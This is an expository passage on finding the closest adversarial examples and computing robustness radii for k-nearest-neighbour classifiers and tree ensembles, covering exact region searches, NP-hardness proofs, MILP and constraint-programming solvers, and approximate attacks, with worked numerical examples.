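
### Screening out programs and constraints

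For any given MNIST input, about 54,000 training images have a different label, so the plain method has to solve about 54,000 programs. Wang and colleagues use two screening rules to skip most of these programs without affecting the answer.

Once the attacker has found an adversarial example at distance r, it can skip the program for $q_j$ if any $C_{ij}$ is greater than r, because that program cannot produce a closer example. In the example with two own-class points, another other-class point at (0, 5) would have a bisector with (0, 1) at distance 3 from the input. The attacker already has an adversarial example at distance 0.75, so it can rule out the new point with one subtraction and one division.

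The rule works best if the attacker finds a good example early, so Wang and colleagues go through the other-class points in order of distance from the input. If the nearest own-class point is at distance a from the input and $q_j$ is at distance b, the triangle inequality implies that their bisector is at least (b − a)/2 from the input. Once b exceeds a + 2r, the attacker can therefore discard $q_j$ and every point after it. On 100 MNIST inputs, sorting and screening left an average of 2.5 programs to solve, compared with 25.5 for screening without sorting. The test eliminated nearly all the other-class points by comparing each with only eight own-class points.

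The other rule removes constraints from the programs that remain. Some own-class points are so far away that the input is already on $q_j$'s side of the bisector between that point and $q_j$. If the input is farther from this bisector than the length of the optimal change, the optimal change cannot reach the bisector, so the constraint's multiplier must be zero. The attacker does not know the optimal length in advance, but moving the input to $q_j$ always succeeds, so the attacker can use the distance to $q_j$ as an upper bound. For example, if the input is at the origin, $q_j$ is at (2, 0) and an own-class point is at (−10, 0), the bisector is the vertical line at −4. No move of length 2 or less can reach it, so the attacker can delete the constraint.

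### Why the attack does not need the whole Voronoi diagram

Computing a complete Voronoi diagram means listing every face, edge and corner of every cell. According to Wang and colleagues, this takes on the order of $n\log n+n^{\lceil d/2\rceil}$ steps for n points with d features, which grows exponentially with d. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, the exponent of n is 392. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell report the same growth for the Delaunay triangulation, the network that joins training points whose cells touch.

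The attack runs in polynomial time, even though its optimum is often a corner, because a few inequalities can describe a shape with an enormous number of corners. A cube in 784 dimensions has $2^{784}$ corners, but 1,568 inequalities define it, and clipping finds its closest point in 784 steps. Similarly, a Voronoi cell is defined by n − 1 inequalities that come directly from the training points, and a solver can move towards the closest point without listing the corners it passes. The attack solves at most n programs of polynomial size, so its total running time is polynomial in both n and d.

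### Several neighbours

For larger k, the regions are the order-k Voronoi cells, with one potential cell for every way of choosing k points from n. Sitawarin, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* that such a cell has at most k(n − k) flat faces, because each of its k training points must be at least as close to the input as each of the n − k others. The boundary for each comparison is again a bisector. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, k-NN is therefore ($\binom{n}{k}$, k(n − k))-decomposable.

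The smallest training set in the experiments of Yang and colleagues that is not a synthetic or two-feature problem has a few hundred records. Their Australian credit data, with 490 training points, illustrates how quickly the numbers grow:

| k | Regions, at most | Constraints per region, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 490 | 489 |
| 3 | 19,488,280 | 1,461 |
| 5 | about 231 billion | 2,425 |

At a thousand programs per second, searching all these regions for one input would take half a second for k = 1, more than five hours for k = 3 and seven years for k = 5. The number of regions is at most $n^k$, which is polynomial for any fixed k, but with k = 5 there are too many to search in practice even for 490 training points, let alone 60,000.

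The binomial count is only an upper bound, because many cells are empty. If the training points lie on a line, the k nearest are always consecutive, so only 488 of the 19.5 million possible triples have a non-empty cell. If there are at least as many features as training points, every set of k points can have a non-empty cell. The attacker does not know in advance which cells are empty and must solve a linear program to check each one.

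Grouping cells with the same outcome helps a little. To change the label of a 3-NN classifier with two classes, the attacker needs two other-class points among the three nearest, and the third may belong to either class. Wang and colleagues therefore choose two other-class points, leave out one own-class point, and require the two chosen points to be closer than all the remaining own-class points. If the 490 credit records were split evenly between the classes, this would give 7.3 million programs with 488 constraints each, instead of 9.7 million differently labelled cells with 1,461 constraints each. That is still far too many programs, and the number grows exponentially with k. Practical attacks therefore search only some of the regions, as QP-greedy does, or explore outwards from the input, as GeoAdEx does.

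In a small example of excusing a point, the input is still at (0, 0) and the own-class points are still at (0, 1) and (0, −1), but the other-class points are at (2, 0) and (3, 0). Under 3-NN, the label changes when both other-class points are among the three nearest. If the attacker excuses (0, −1), both only have to be closer than (0, 1). The point (3, 0) is the harder one to bring within range, and the closest solution is (1.2, −0.4), at distance 1.265. Excusing (0, 1) instead gives the mirror image, (1.2, 0.4). If the attacker excused neither, the closest solution would be (1.333, 0), at distance 1.333. Under 1-NN, the same training points give a radius of 0.75, so the extra neighbours make this particular input harder to attack.

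Borders also cause more problems when k is larger than 1, because an order-k cell can be empty even when its relaxed version, which includes the borders, is not. This can't happen with order-1 cells if the training points are distinct, since each cell contains the area around its own training point. But suppose the training points are the four corners of a square. Two opposite corners are never strictly the two nearest, so their order-2 cell is empty, but the relaxed cell contains the centre of the square and nothing else, because the centre is equally far from all four corners. Sitawarin and colleagues assume that such coincidences don't occur, and note that adding a little random noise to the training points removes them in practice.

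Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, handle the strict inequalities exactly. They first solve a linear program to find a point that satisfies every strict inequality by the largest possible margin. If this margin is positive, the region is non-empty, and they relax the inequalities and find its closest point as usual. If that point lies on the border, another linear program finds a direction into the interior, and a short enough step in that direction gives a valid adversarial example. Unlike a fixed safety margin, this procedure cannot mistakenly delete a thin region.

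### A lower bound that costs the same for every k

The exact radius becomes slow to compute with several neighbours, but Wang and colleagues extend the single-bisector bound to any odd k with almost no extra computation. Let m = (k + 1)/2, the number of votes needed for a majority. The label changes only if the k nearest points include at least m other-class points, and therefore at most m − 1 own-class points.

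Consider one of these other-class points, $q_j$. It has to be closer than all but at most m − 1 of the own-class points, so the attacker can ignore up to m − 1 of its bisectors. The best ones to ignore are the most distant. The attacker must still travel at least as far as the m-th most distant bisector, and we can call this distance $D_j$. Since m different other-class points must meet the condition at once, the attacker must also travel at least as far as the m-th smallest of the $D_j$:

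$$\rho(f,x)\;\ge\;\text{the } m\text{-th smallest over } j \text{ of } \big(\text{the } m\text{-th largest over } i \text{ of } C_{ij}\big).$$

In the 3-NN example, m is 2. Both bisectors of (2, 0) are 0.671 away from the input, and both bisectors of (3, 0) are 1.265 away. The second smallest of the $D_j$ is therefore 1.265, which here equals the exact radius. In general the bound is lower than the radius because, as for 1-NN, it does not account for corners. It can also leave out different own-class points for each other-class point, whereas a real attack has to deal with a single set of neighbours.

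Nearly all of the work goes into computing the table of $C_{ij}$, which does not depend on k. Picking the m-th largest entry takes no longer than picking the largest, up to a constant factor. The bound also works with more than two classes if the attacker treats all the other labels as one class. The point's own class cannot lose the vote while it holds a majority, so any successful attack must take that majority away. That may not be enough to change the label, since the point's own class can still win with two votes out of five if the other three go to different classes. The bound remains valid in such cases but may be loose.

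### How much of the cost is unavoidable

Having many regions doesn't prove that the problem is hard, because a better algorithm might not need to list them. The most precise answer on how hard it is comes from research on counterfactual explanations, where finding the closest counterfactual is the same minimisation problem. Barceló and colleagues study the yes-or-no version, in which the task is to decide whether k-NN gives a different label to some input within a given distance of the original.

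For straight-line distance and any fixed odd k, they confirm that the answer can be found in polynomial time, by much the same search through polyhedra. They also show that the question is NP-complete if k is part of the problem and can grow with the training set. As *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) explains, a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem would imply P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The question is also W[1]-hard with k as the parameter. Under widely believed assumptions, this rules out any algorithm whose running time is some function of k multiplied by a fixed power of n, so the exponent of n has to grow with k in the worst case, as it does in the exhaustive search.

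The proof turns a question about networks into an attack on k-NN. A clique is a group of nodes that are all connected to one another, and deciding whether a network contains a clique of m nodes is a classic hard problem, even when every node has the same number of connections. The construction has four steps:

1. Represent each node by an other-class training point, and place all of these points at the same distance α from the input.
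2. Arrange them so that connected nodes are also exactly α apart, and unconnected nodes are slightly further apart.
3. Put m own-class points at the input, or extremely close to it, and set k = 2m − 1. The attacker now has to get as close to m of the other-class points as to the input's original position.
4. Ask whether an attack exists within distance $\alpha\sqrt{m/(2(m+1))}$.

If the m chosen nodes form a clique, their points and the input are all α apart, so they form a regular simplex, which generalises the equilateral triangle to any number of dimensions. Its centre is equally far from every corner, and its distance from the input is the one in step 4. If any two of the chosen nodes are unconnected, the points are too spread out, and the attacker has to move the input slightly further. An algorithm that could answer the k-NN question quickly would therefore find cliques quickly.

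These results concern the worst case, and the training sets in the proof are highly artificial. Real data may have few non-empty cells near an input, or a nearby attack that is easy to find. Still, the results imply that a general method is unlikely to keep the exact attack's guarantee and also scale to large k on every dataset.

### Neighbours under other distances

In an attack on k-NN, the classifier uses one distance to choose neighbours, and the attacker may use a different one to measure the change to the input. The shape of the cells depends only on the classifier's distance. If that is the straight-line distance, the cells are convex polyhedra whatever norm the attacker uses, and minimising the L1 or L-infinity change gives a linear program over the same constraints. In the example with one own-class point, the smallest L-infinity change is 0.5, at (0.5, −0.5), and the smallest L1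 change is 0.75, at (0.75, 0).

Cosine distance, which compares only the directions of points from the origin, is also easy to handle. Once every training point is scaled to length 1, testing which of two training points is closer to an input is again a linear comparison, so the cells are cones with flat sides.

Under L1 distance, unlike L2, a training point's cell may not be convex, because absolute values do not cancel the way squares do. Suppose the training points are (0, 0) and (3, 1). The L1 border between them follows the vertical line x = 2 below the horizontal axis, slants left between heights 0 and 1, and follows the vertical line x = 1 above that. The points (1.9, 0) and (0.9, 2) both belong to the cell of (0, 0), but their midpoint, (1.4, 1), belongs to the cell of (3, 1). A search for the closest point in a non-convex cell can get stuck at one that is only locally closest. For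 some pairs of training points, such as (0, 0) and (2, 2), entire quarter-planes are equally far from both, so the tie-breaking rule decides the label of a large area.

The exact attack still works in principle. Cutting the space at every coordinate of every training point produces a grid of boxes. The absolute values are linear within each box, so the cells split into convex polyhedra. But there can be $(n+1)^d$ boxes, which is $3^{784}$ with only two training points and 784 features.

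Barceló and colleagues show that this explosion reflects the difficulty of the problem itself. With L1 distance for both the neighbours and the change, the problem is NP-complete even for 1-NN with one training point in each class. Their proof encodes a packing problem in which each item has a weight and a value, and the goal is to fit at least half of the total value into a knapsack of limited capacity. Each feature represents an item. The input starts at zero, the other-class point's coordinate equals the item's weight, and the own-class point's coordinate is smaller by an amount proportional to the item's value. Moving a feature up to the own-class coordinate brings the input closer to both points by the same amount, so it gains nothing. Only the short move from there to the other-class coordinate helps the attacker, who must therefore move the feature by almost the item's full weight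 before gaining any of its value. Choosing which features to move is then equivalent to choosing which items to pack.

The problem is also NP-complete for every odd k when all features are binary and distance is the number of features that differ (the Hamming distance). This version is easy with one training point per class, because every useful flip helps by the same amount and the attacker only has to count them. The difficulty comes from having to satisfy constraints from many training points at once. Barceló and colleagues still report that general-purpose solvers handled 1-NN problems with hundreds of features and thousands of training points in under two minutes. In one case, the smallest change that caused a black-and-white image of a 4 to be classified as a 9 flipped 13 of its 784 pixels.

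## Tree ensembles: why exact search is hard and how solvers do it

A decision tree has one region per leaf, so an attacker can search all its regions in a single pass. A random forest or boosted ensemble can have a region for every combination of leaves, and ten small trees already have too many combinations to search one at a time.

### Regions as overlapping boxes

Clipping an input to a leaf's box gives the closest point in the box under L1, L2 and L-infinity, because no other point in the box changes any feature by less. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal prove this in *Counterfactual Maps* (2026).

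The overlap of the boxes in a leaf tuple is also a box. For each feature, its lower limit is the largest of the leaves' lower limits, and its upper limit is the smallest of their upper limits. Clipping therefore still finds a region's closest point almost instantly.

Exact search is hard because a tree ensemble can have so many regions. Yang and colleagues give an upper bound of $L^T$ for $T$ trees with $L$ leaves each. Ten trees with 32 leaves each have $32^{10}=2^{50}$ leaf tuples, about 1.1 quadrillion, and checking them all at a million per second would take about 36 years.

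An ensemble of three trees with one test each is small enough to search by hand. Tree 1 votes +1 if $x_1$ is above 0.5, tree 2 votes +1 if $x_2$ is above 0.4, and tree 3 votes +1 if $x_1$ is above 0.8. Each tree votes −1 if its test fails. The input (0.3, 0.2) gets three votes of −1, and the attacker wants a positive total.

| Votes of trees 1, 2, 3 | Region | Total | Change needed | L-infinity |
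|---|---|---|---|---|
| −, −, − | $x_1 \le 0.5$, $x_2 \le 0.4$ | −3 | | |
| −, +, − | $x_1 \le 0.5$, $x_2 > 0.4$ | −1 | | |
| +, −, − | $0.5 < x_1 \le 0.8$, $x_2 \le 0.4$ | −1 | | |
| +, +, − | $0.5 < x_1 \le 0.8$, $x_2 > 0.4$ | +1 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.2 |
| +, −, + | $x_1 > 0.8$, $x_2 \le 0.4$ | +1 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| +, +, + | $x_1 > 0.8$, $x_2 > 0.4$ | +3 | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.5 |
| −, −, + | empty | | | |
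| −, +, + | empty | | | |

The last two tuples are empty because $x_1$ cannot be both at most 0.5 and above 0.8. Three of the other six have a positive total, and the closest of them is 0.2 away. The same region is the closest under L1 (0.4) and L2 (0.283). An attacker who wants to minimise the number of changed features (the L0 distance) would instead choose the fifth row, where only $x_1$ has to change.

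### Checking pairs is enough

A leaf tuple is non-empty exactly when every two of its boxes overlap. If a point lies in all the boxes, every two of them overlap at that point. Chen and colleagues prove the converse one feature at a time.

In a single feature, each box covers an interval $(l_i, r_i]$. If every two boxes overlap, every left end is below every right end, so the largest left end is below the smallest right end. Any value between these two ends lies in every interval. Choosing such a value for each feature gives a point that lies in every box.

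Ten trees with 32 leaves each give $2^{50}$ tuples with one leaf per tree, but only 46,080 pairs of leaves from different trees. A table of which pairs overlap is enough to identify the empty tuples, because axis-aligned boxes share a point whenever every two of them overlap. This rule fails for ensembles of oblique trees, whose leaves need not be boxes. For example, three thin strips along the sides of a triangle overlap in pairs near its corners, but no point lies in all three.

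### Why a fast general algorithm is unlikely

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding adversarial examples for tree ensembles is NP-complete, by showing that an attacker could use them to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem has a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", each containing three variables or their negations. The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. If there are m clauses, the construction works as follows:

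1. Give each variable a feature, and read a value above 0.5 as true and any other value as false.
2. Turn each clause into a tree that tests its three variables in sequence. Exactly one path through the tree makes the clause false. For "a or not b or c", it is the path where a is false, b is true and c is false.
3. Give the leaf at the end of that path the value −m, and give the tree's other leaves the value +1.

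The ensemble's total is m if every clause is true and at most −m + (m − 1) = −1 otherwise, so it is positive exactly where the variables satisfy all the clauses. Making one clause false easily gives an input with a negative total. Any adversarial example for that input, at any distance, solves the 3-SAT problem.

The trees in this proof have only three tests and four leaves each, so the problem is hard even when the trees are shallow. The choice of norm does not matter either, because the proof shows that it is hard to find any point with the other label, whatever its distance.

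Unlike the forests in the proof, real forests usually come with a training set that contains many inputs with the other label. The proof can be adapted to this case by adding a tree that tests a new feature and has a leaf with a huge positive value very far from the input. This gives the attacker an easy adversarial example, but deciding whether there is a closer one still means solving the 3-SAT problem. Because the new leaf can be arbitrarily far away, even an algorithm guaranteed only to get within ten times the true radius would solve 3-SAT. Unless P = NP, no fast attack can be reliably close to the optimum on every ensemble.

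All of this concerns the worst case. Kantchelian and colleagues note that the ensembles produced by ordinary training may be easy to attack. Whether they are has to be tested by experiment, and it depends on how well solvers can exploit the ensembles' structure.

### The search as a mixed-integer program

Kantchelian and colleagues use a solver for mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs), in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their program has a variable for each distinct test, equal to 1 if the test is true and 0 if it is false, and a variable for each leaf, equal to 1 if the input reaches it. Ten trees with 32 leaves each need at most 310 test variables and 320 leaf variables, so the program stays small even when the number of regions is enormous.

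They illustrate it with a single tree on two features, here called u and v. The root tests whether u < 2. If so, the tree tests whether u < 1, which leads to leaf 1 (value −2) when true and leaf 2 (value 1) when false. Otherwise, it tests whether v < 1, which leads to leaf 3 (value −1) when true and leaf 4 (value 2) when false. (Their diagram's caption gives leaf 3 the value 1, but their program uses −1; the solution is the same either way.) The input (0, 3) reaches leaf 1, so the attacker needs a leaf with a positive value.

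Let $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ stand for the tests u < 2, u < 1 and v < 1, and $l_1$ to $l_4$ for the leaves. Predicate consistency constraints keep the tests from contradicting one another. Any u below 1 is also below 2, so

$$p_1 \le p_0.$$

Leaf consistency constraints connect the tests to the leaves:

$$l_1+l_2+l_3+l_4=1, \qquad l_1+l_2=p_0=1-(l_3+l_4),$$
$$l_1\le p_1\le 1-l_2, \qquad l_3\le p_2\le 1-l_4.$$

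For example, if $p_0=1$ and $p_1=0$, the second equation sets $l_3$ and $l_4$ to zero, the next constraint sets $l_1$ to zero, and $l_2$ must then be 1. Whole-number values for the test variables always force whole-number values for the leaf variables, so the program can let the leaf variables take any value between 0 and 1. This leaves the solver with fewer variables whose values it has to try out.

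A single mislabelling constraint requires the new total to have the opposite sign:

$$-2l_1+l_2-l_3+2l_4\ge 0.$$

In an ensemble, each tree has its own leaf constraints, while the mislabelling constraint sums the leaf values across all the trees. Predicate consistency links the trees by ordering all the thresholds on a feature, whichever trees they come from, so the program excludes empty leaf tuples. The mislabelling constraint has a small flaw, because it accepts a total of exactly zero, which the classifier still labels negative. Requiring a small positive total fixes this.

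The objective is also linear. Under squared L2, leaving u below 1 costs nothing, moving it to between 1 and 2 costs 1, and moving it to 2 or more costs 4. The expression $4-3p_0-p_1$ produces these three costs. Moving v below 1 costs 4, so the full objective is

$$\text{minimise } 4-3p_0-p_1+4p_2.$$

The attacker computes the squares in advance as constants, so L2 does not require a quadratic program here. For L0, the objective becomes $1-p_1+p_2$. For L-infinity, the program minimises an extra variable b subject to $2-p_0-p_1\le b$ and $2p_2\le b$. Kantchelian and colleagues handle strict inequalities by adding a margin of $10^{-4}$, about the size of the solver's numerical tolerance.

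### How the solver finds and proves the optimum

MILP solvers use branch and bound. They first let the test variables also take fractional values, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. Dropping the whole-number requirement cannot raise the minimum, so the linear program's minimum is a lower bound on that of the original problem.

In the one-tree example, the relaxed minimum under squared L2 is 2/3. The solution has $p_0=1$ and $p_1=1/3$, which puts it one-third in leaf 1 and two-thirds in leaf 2, for a total of zero. No real input can be in two leaves at once, so the solver splits the problem into two cases. If $p_1=1$, the input must be in leaf 1, which violates the mislabelling constraint. If $p_1=0$, the best solution is entirely in leaf 2 and has squared distance 1. These are the only two cases, so the closest adversarial example is (1, 3), at distance 1.

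A large ensemble may require many such splits, and each split can lead to two more. To save work, the solver abandons any branch whose lower bound is at least the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far. If it runs out of time, that distance is still an upper bound on the radius, and the lowest bound among the unfinished branches is a lower bound. The two bounds converge faster when the relaxed minimum is close to the true minimum, but Chen and colleagues found large gaps between these minima on boosted ensembles.

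### Leaf tuples as cliques

Chen and colleagues use a graph to decide whether an attack exists within L-infinity distance ε of the input. Each leaf whose box comes within ε of the input is a node, and two nodes are connected if their boxes overlap. Leaves of the same tree never overlap, so a clique contains at most one leaf per tree. Boxes that overlap pairwise all share a common point, so a clique with one leaf from every tree is a non-empty leaf tuple. The points within ε of the input also form a box under L-infinity, so the same rule guarantees that the tuple's region comes within ε of the input. An attack exists exactly when the total leaf value of some such clique has the opposite sign from the original prediction.

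This shortcut fails for L1 and L2 because the points within ε of the input don't form a box. In the three-tree example, the areas $x_1>0.5$ and $x_2>0.4$ are each 0.2 from the input, but their overlap is 0.283 away under L2. With ε = 0.25, the graph would contain a clique that no permitted attack can reach. A search under these norms must measure the distance to the box where the areas overlap.

To list the cliques, Chen and colleagues merge the trees one at a time. They intersect every box of the first tree with every box of the second, keep the non-empty overlaps, and intersect those with the boxes of the third, and so on. Discarding an empty overlap also rules out every combination that would extend it. Even so, with a hundred trees, the number of overlaps usually becomes unmanageable long before the last tree is merged.

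For large ensembles, they therefore stop early and compute only a bound. They divide the trees into small groups, merge the trees only within each group, and add up the highest total from every group. No input within ε can have a higher total than this sum, so if the sum is negative, no attack of size ε exists. The bound may be loose because it ignores conflicts between groups. For example, if one tree votes +1 above a threshold and another votes +1 below it, no input can get both votes, but the bound counts both unless the two trees are in the same group. Merging groups tightens the bound, which becomes exact when only one group is left. Repeating the test with different values of ε then gives a lower bound on the radius.

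### Searching the most promising tuples first

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) points out that the merging procedure often stalls after a few rounds, because the work required for each round grows exponentially. The procedure also produces an actual adversarial example only if it runs to the end. The paper's algorithm, Veritas, searches the same graph but builds leaf tuples one leaf at a time, starting with the most promising.

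Veritas scores each partial tuple by adding the values of the leaves chosen so far to the highest leaf value in each remaining tree, counting only leaves that still overlap the partial tuple. The leaves counted for the remaining trees may conflict, so the score is an upper bound on the total of any completion. Veritas always extends the partial tuple with the highest score. Once the highest-scoring tuple is complete, no other tuple can have a higher total, because every unfinished one has a score that is no higher.

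Suppose we use Veritas to check whether the three-tree example has an attack of L-infinity size 0.25. Tree 3's +1 leaf is out of reach, so the starting score is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Choosing the +1 leaf in tree 1 keeps the score at 1, while choosing the −1 leaf lowers it to −1. The same is true in tree 2. After three choices, Veritas reaches a complete tuple with a total of 1, which shows that the attack exists, without exploring either branch with a score of −1.

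Veritas can also give useful answers when it has to stop early. The highest remaining score is an upper bound on the total, so if it is negative, there is no adversarial example within ε. Veritas can also give less weight to the estimate for the remaining trees, which favours nearly finished partial tuples and so completes some tuples quickly. A complete tuple with a positive total gives an adversarial example within ε. Repeating the search with different values of ε gives lower and upper bounds on the radius.

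Devos and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits, using boosted ensembles with 50 trees of depth 5 for each digit. In 1,260 searches for an image that the model would label as a particular wrong digit, Veritas found a provably exact L-infinity distance 99 per cent of the time. Whole-number pixel values helped, because the bounds only had to narrow the answer down to a single integer. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) also searches leaf tuples, but it changes one leaf at a time and gives up the guarantee for speed.

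### Ensembles that are easy to search

Exact search is fast for a single tree, and also for many trees if there are very few features. Ten trees with 32 leaves each have 310 tests. With two features, the thresholds divide the plane into at most 156 × 156 = 24,336 cells, so at most 24,336 of the $2^{50}$ leaf tuples can be non-empty. Chen and colleagues show that the search takes polynomial time for any fixed number of features, but the exponent is the number of features, so this does not help with 784-pixel images.

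Exact search is easy under L-infinity for ensembles of stumps, which are trees with only one test, however many features the ensemble uses. In *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, Andriushchenko and Hein group the stumps by feature. Each stump depends on only one feature, so the ensemble's total is a sum of separate functions, one per feature. L-infinity lets the attacker change every feature by up to ε regardless of the others, so the attacker can pick the best value for each feature separately and add up the results. With T stumps, this takes time proportional to T log T, mostly to sort the thresholds.

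In the three-tree example, trees 1 and 3 together contribute −2 when $x_1$ is at most 0.5, 0 when it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and +2 when it is above 0.8. Tree 2 contributes −1 or +1. With changes slightly above 0.2, the attacker can raise the contribution of trees 1 and 3 to 0 and that of tree 2 to +1, for a total of +1. With smaller changes the total stays at −3, so the radius is 0.2. This calculation doesn't require listing any leaf tuples.

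The L0 radius is also easy to compute for stumps, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues showed in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (2020). The attacker works out how far changing each feature to any value could shift the total towards the other class, then changes the features with the largest shifts first. In the example, $x_1$ can raise the total by 4 and $x_2$ by 2. Changing $x_1$ alone raises the total from −3 to +1, so the L0 radius is 1.

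Under L1 and L2, however, the problem is NP-complete even for stumps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues prove this by reduction from the knapsack problem, which is also used in the hardness proof for nearest neighbours under L1. An item's weight is how much of the attacker's distance budget it takes to move a feature across its threshold, and its value is the resulting change in the total. The budget limits the sum of the distances under L1 and the sum of their squares under L2. Finding some adversarial example may be trivial here, unlike in the 3-SAT proof, because the attacker can change every feature. The hard part is choosing which features to change when the budget does not cover them all.

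Wang, Zhang and colleagues adapt a good approximation method for knapsack problems. They round distances to multiples of a small step, then go through the features one by one and record the best total the attacker can reach with each possible budget. The rounding always favours the attacker, so the method may underestimate the radius but never overestimates it. This approach does not extend to deeper trees, because a deeper tree may depend on several features at once.

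Exact search is also easy for deeper trees if their thresholds are far enough apart. Suppose that whenever two trees test the same feature, their thresholds differ by more than 2ε. Then, for any input, at most one tree has thresholds on that feature within ε of the input's value, so an attacker limited to ε influences each tree through a separate set of features. The attacker can find the smallest change that flips each tree separately and, if every tree has one vote, flip the trees that need the smallest changes until the majority changes. Calzavara and colleagues call these models large-spread ensembles and train forests to have this property. The three-tree example has two thresholds on $x_1$ that are 0.3 apart, so it meets the condition only for ε below 0.15, which is too small to find its radius of 0.2.

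### Newer exact solvers

Much of the recent progress comes from research on counterfactual explanations. A common baseline is OCEAN, a MILP that Parmentier and Vidal published in 2021. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes how OCEAN represents the input's route through each tree as a flow. One unit enters at the root, and each test sends it to the left or right child until it reaches a leaf. Further constraints keep each feature's value consistent across the trees.

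*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) replaces the MILP with constraint programming, which keeps a list of possible values for every variable and deletes those that can no longer work. Its solver, CPCF, uses the thresholds to divide each feature into numbered intervals. All the values in an interval lead to the same leaves, so the solver only has to choose an interval for each feature.

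In the three-tree example, $x_1$ has three intervals, at L1 distances of 0, 0.2 and 0.5 from the input, and $x_2$ has two, at distances of 0 and 0.2. Suppose the solver has already found the adversarial example at distance 0.4 and now tries the +1 leaf of tree 3. This leaf allows only the third interval of $x_1$, which rules out the −1 leaf of tree 1. Any point in the leaf is also at least 0.5 from the input, so the solver can abandon this leaf without looking at $x_2$.

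MaxSAT solvers use only true-or-false variables. Some clauses describe the trees and must hold. Others have weights that measure how much the input changes, and the solver minimises the total weight of the clauses it breaks. This works well for hard-voting forests, where each tree casts one vote and the solver only has to count votes. Soft-voting forests add up fractional scores, and encoding this sum takes many more clauses.

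Khouna, Emine and colleagues compared these methods on ten tabular datasets, using ensembles of 100 trees of depth at most 5. Such an ensemble can have up to $2^{500}$ leaf tuples. Even so, CPCF and OCEAN each found the optimum and proved it optimal for more than 99 per cent of the inputs, within 15 minutes per input. MaxSAT was the fastest on hard-voting forests, and CPCF was the fastest on soft-voting forests and XGBoost models, although OCEAN was about as fast as CPCF excluding the time to build the program.

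This is good evidence that trained ensembles can be much easier to search than the worst case. However, none of the datasets had more than 59 features after encoding, and the comparison did not include L-infinity. Image classifiers with hundreds of features and deeper trees may be much harder.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which combine logic with arithmetic, answer yes-or-no questions about a model. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) uses one to check whether models of earthquake-induced ground movement satisfy physical rules. The solver searches for an input that breaks a rule, and if it proves that none exists, the rule holds everywhere. To test robustness, the rule would be that no input within ε of a given input gets a different label. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) counts inputs rather than giving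 only a yes-or-no answer, but it does not search for the closest adversarial example.

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal run the exact region-based attack with an index of the regions, and do most of the computation before they see any input. They convert the forest into a single set of labelled boxes that gives the same predictions, using a method that avoids listing every leaf tuple. They then build a search tree for each label, in which each node stores a box enclosing all the boxes below it. The distance from an input to an enclosing box is a lower bound on its distance to every box inside. The search repeatedly opens the nearest unopened enclosing box, and stops when none is closer than the closest region found so far.

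The size of the index varied widely between forests with the same number and depth of trees. With 100 trees of depth 5, the index had about 280 nodes for a dataset on criminal reoffending, whose features were all categorical or binary. It had about 4.5 million for a diabetes dataset with eight numerical features. Numerical features usually produce many more distinct thresholds, and therefore more boxes. Even with the larger index, a search visited only about 700 nodes on average. The main bottleneck is building the set of boxes, and the number of boxes grows exponentially in the worst case.

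## Approximate searches when there are too many regions

When a nearest-neighbour classifier or a tree ensemble has too many regions to search exhaustively, an attacker can settle for a nearby adversarial example instead of the closest one. The distance from the input to any point that the classifier labels differently is still an upper bound on the robustness radius. The methods in this section differ mainly in how they choose where to search.

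The same small example works for all the attacks on k-NN. Seven training points lie on a line, with blue points at 0, 1 and 3 and red points at 2, 6, 7 and 8. The classifier uses three neighbours. On a line, the three nearest points are always consecutive, so there are five regions:

| Three nearest points | Region | Votes | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | below 1.5 | blue, blue, red | blue |
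| 1, 2, 3 | 1.5 to 3.5 | blue, red, blue | blue |
| 2, 3, 6 | 3.5 to 4.5 | red, blue, red | red |
| 3, 6, 7 | 4.5 to 5.5 | blue, red, red | red |
| 6, 7, 8 | above 5.5 | red, red, red | red |

The input is 0.5, which the classifier labels blue. The label first changes just past 3.5, so the robustness radius is 3.

### Searching the regions around nearby training points

Yang and colleagues designed the approximate region-based attack for both k-NN and tree ensembles. It has three steps:

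1. Among the training points whose own label differs from the input's predicted label, find the s′ points closest to the input.
2. Identify the region that contains each of these points.
3. Solve the usual program for each region, and return the closest solution.

Identifying the regions takes little computation. For k-NN, the attacker finds the k training points nearest to the chosen point, counting the point itself, and these define the cell. For a forest, the attacker runs the point through every tree and records the leaves it reaches. The attacker never solves a program for an empty region, because every region on the list contains a training point. This helps a great deal with forests, since Yang and colleagues found that most leaf tuples were empty in forests trained on real data.

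The approximate attack searched 50 regions for 3-NN and 100 for random forests. Its running time grows with s′, the number of regions searched, instead of with s, the total number of regions, but the individual programs are no smaller than in the exact search. For k-NN, Sitawarin and Wagner note that the number of constraints per program grows roughly in proportion to k, so the attack slows down as k rises even if s′ stays at 50.

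The output can have the same label as the input, because a classifier can give a training point a different label from the one in the training data. Yang and colleagues overlook this when they claim that the output's label always differs from the input's because every region they search contains a training point with a different label. In the example, the training point at 2 is red, but its two closest neighbours are blue, so the classifier labels its whole region blue. The attack tries this region first, because the point at 2 is the red point closest to the input, and finds the border at 1.5. An attacker who did not check the label would report a successful attack of size 1, when the radius is 3. The reported distance would not be an upper bound on the radius, and the classifier would look less robust than it is.

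The attacker can easily close this gap by running the classifier on the training point and skipping the region if the label matches the input's. This works because the classifier gives every point in a region the same label. UCSD ML's description of the attack avoids the problem by requiring a region to contain a training point and the classifier's label for the region to differ from the input's.

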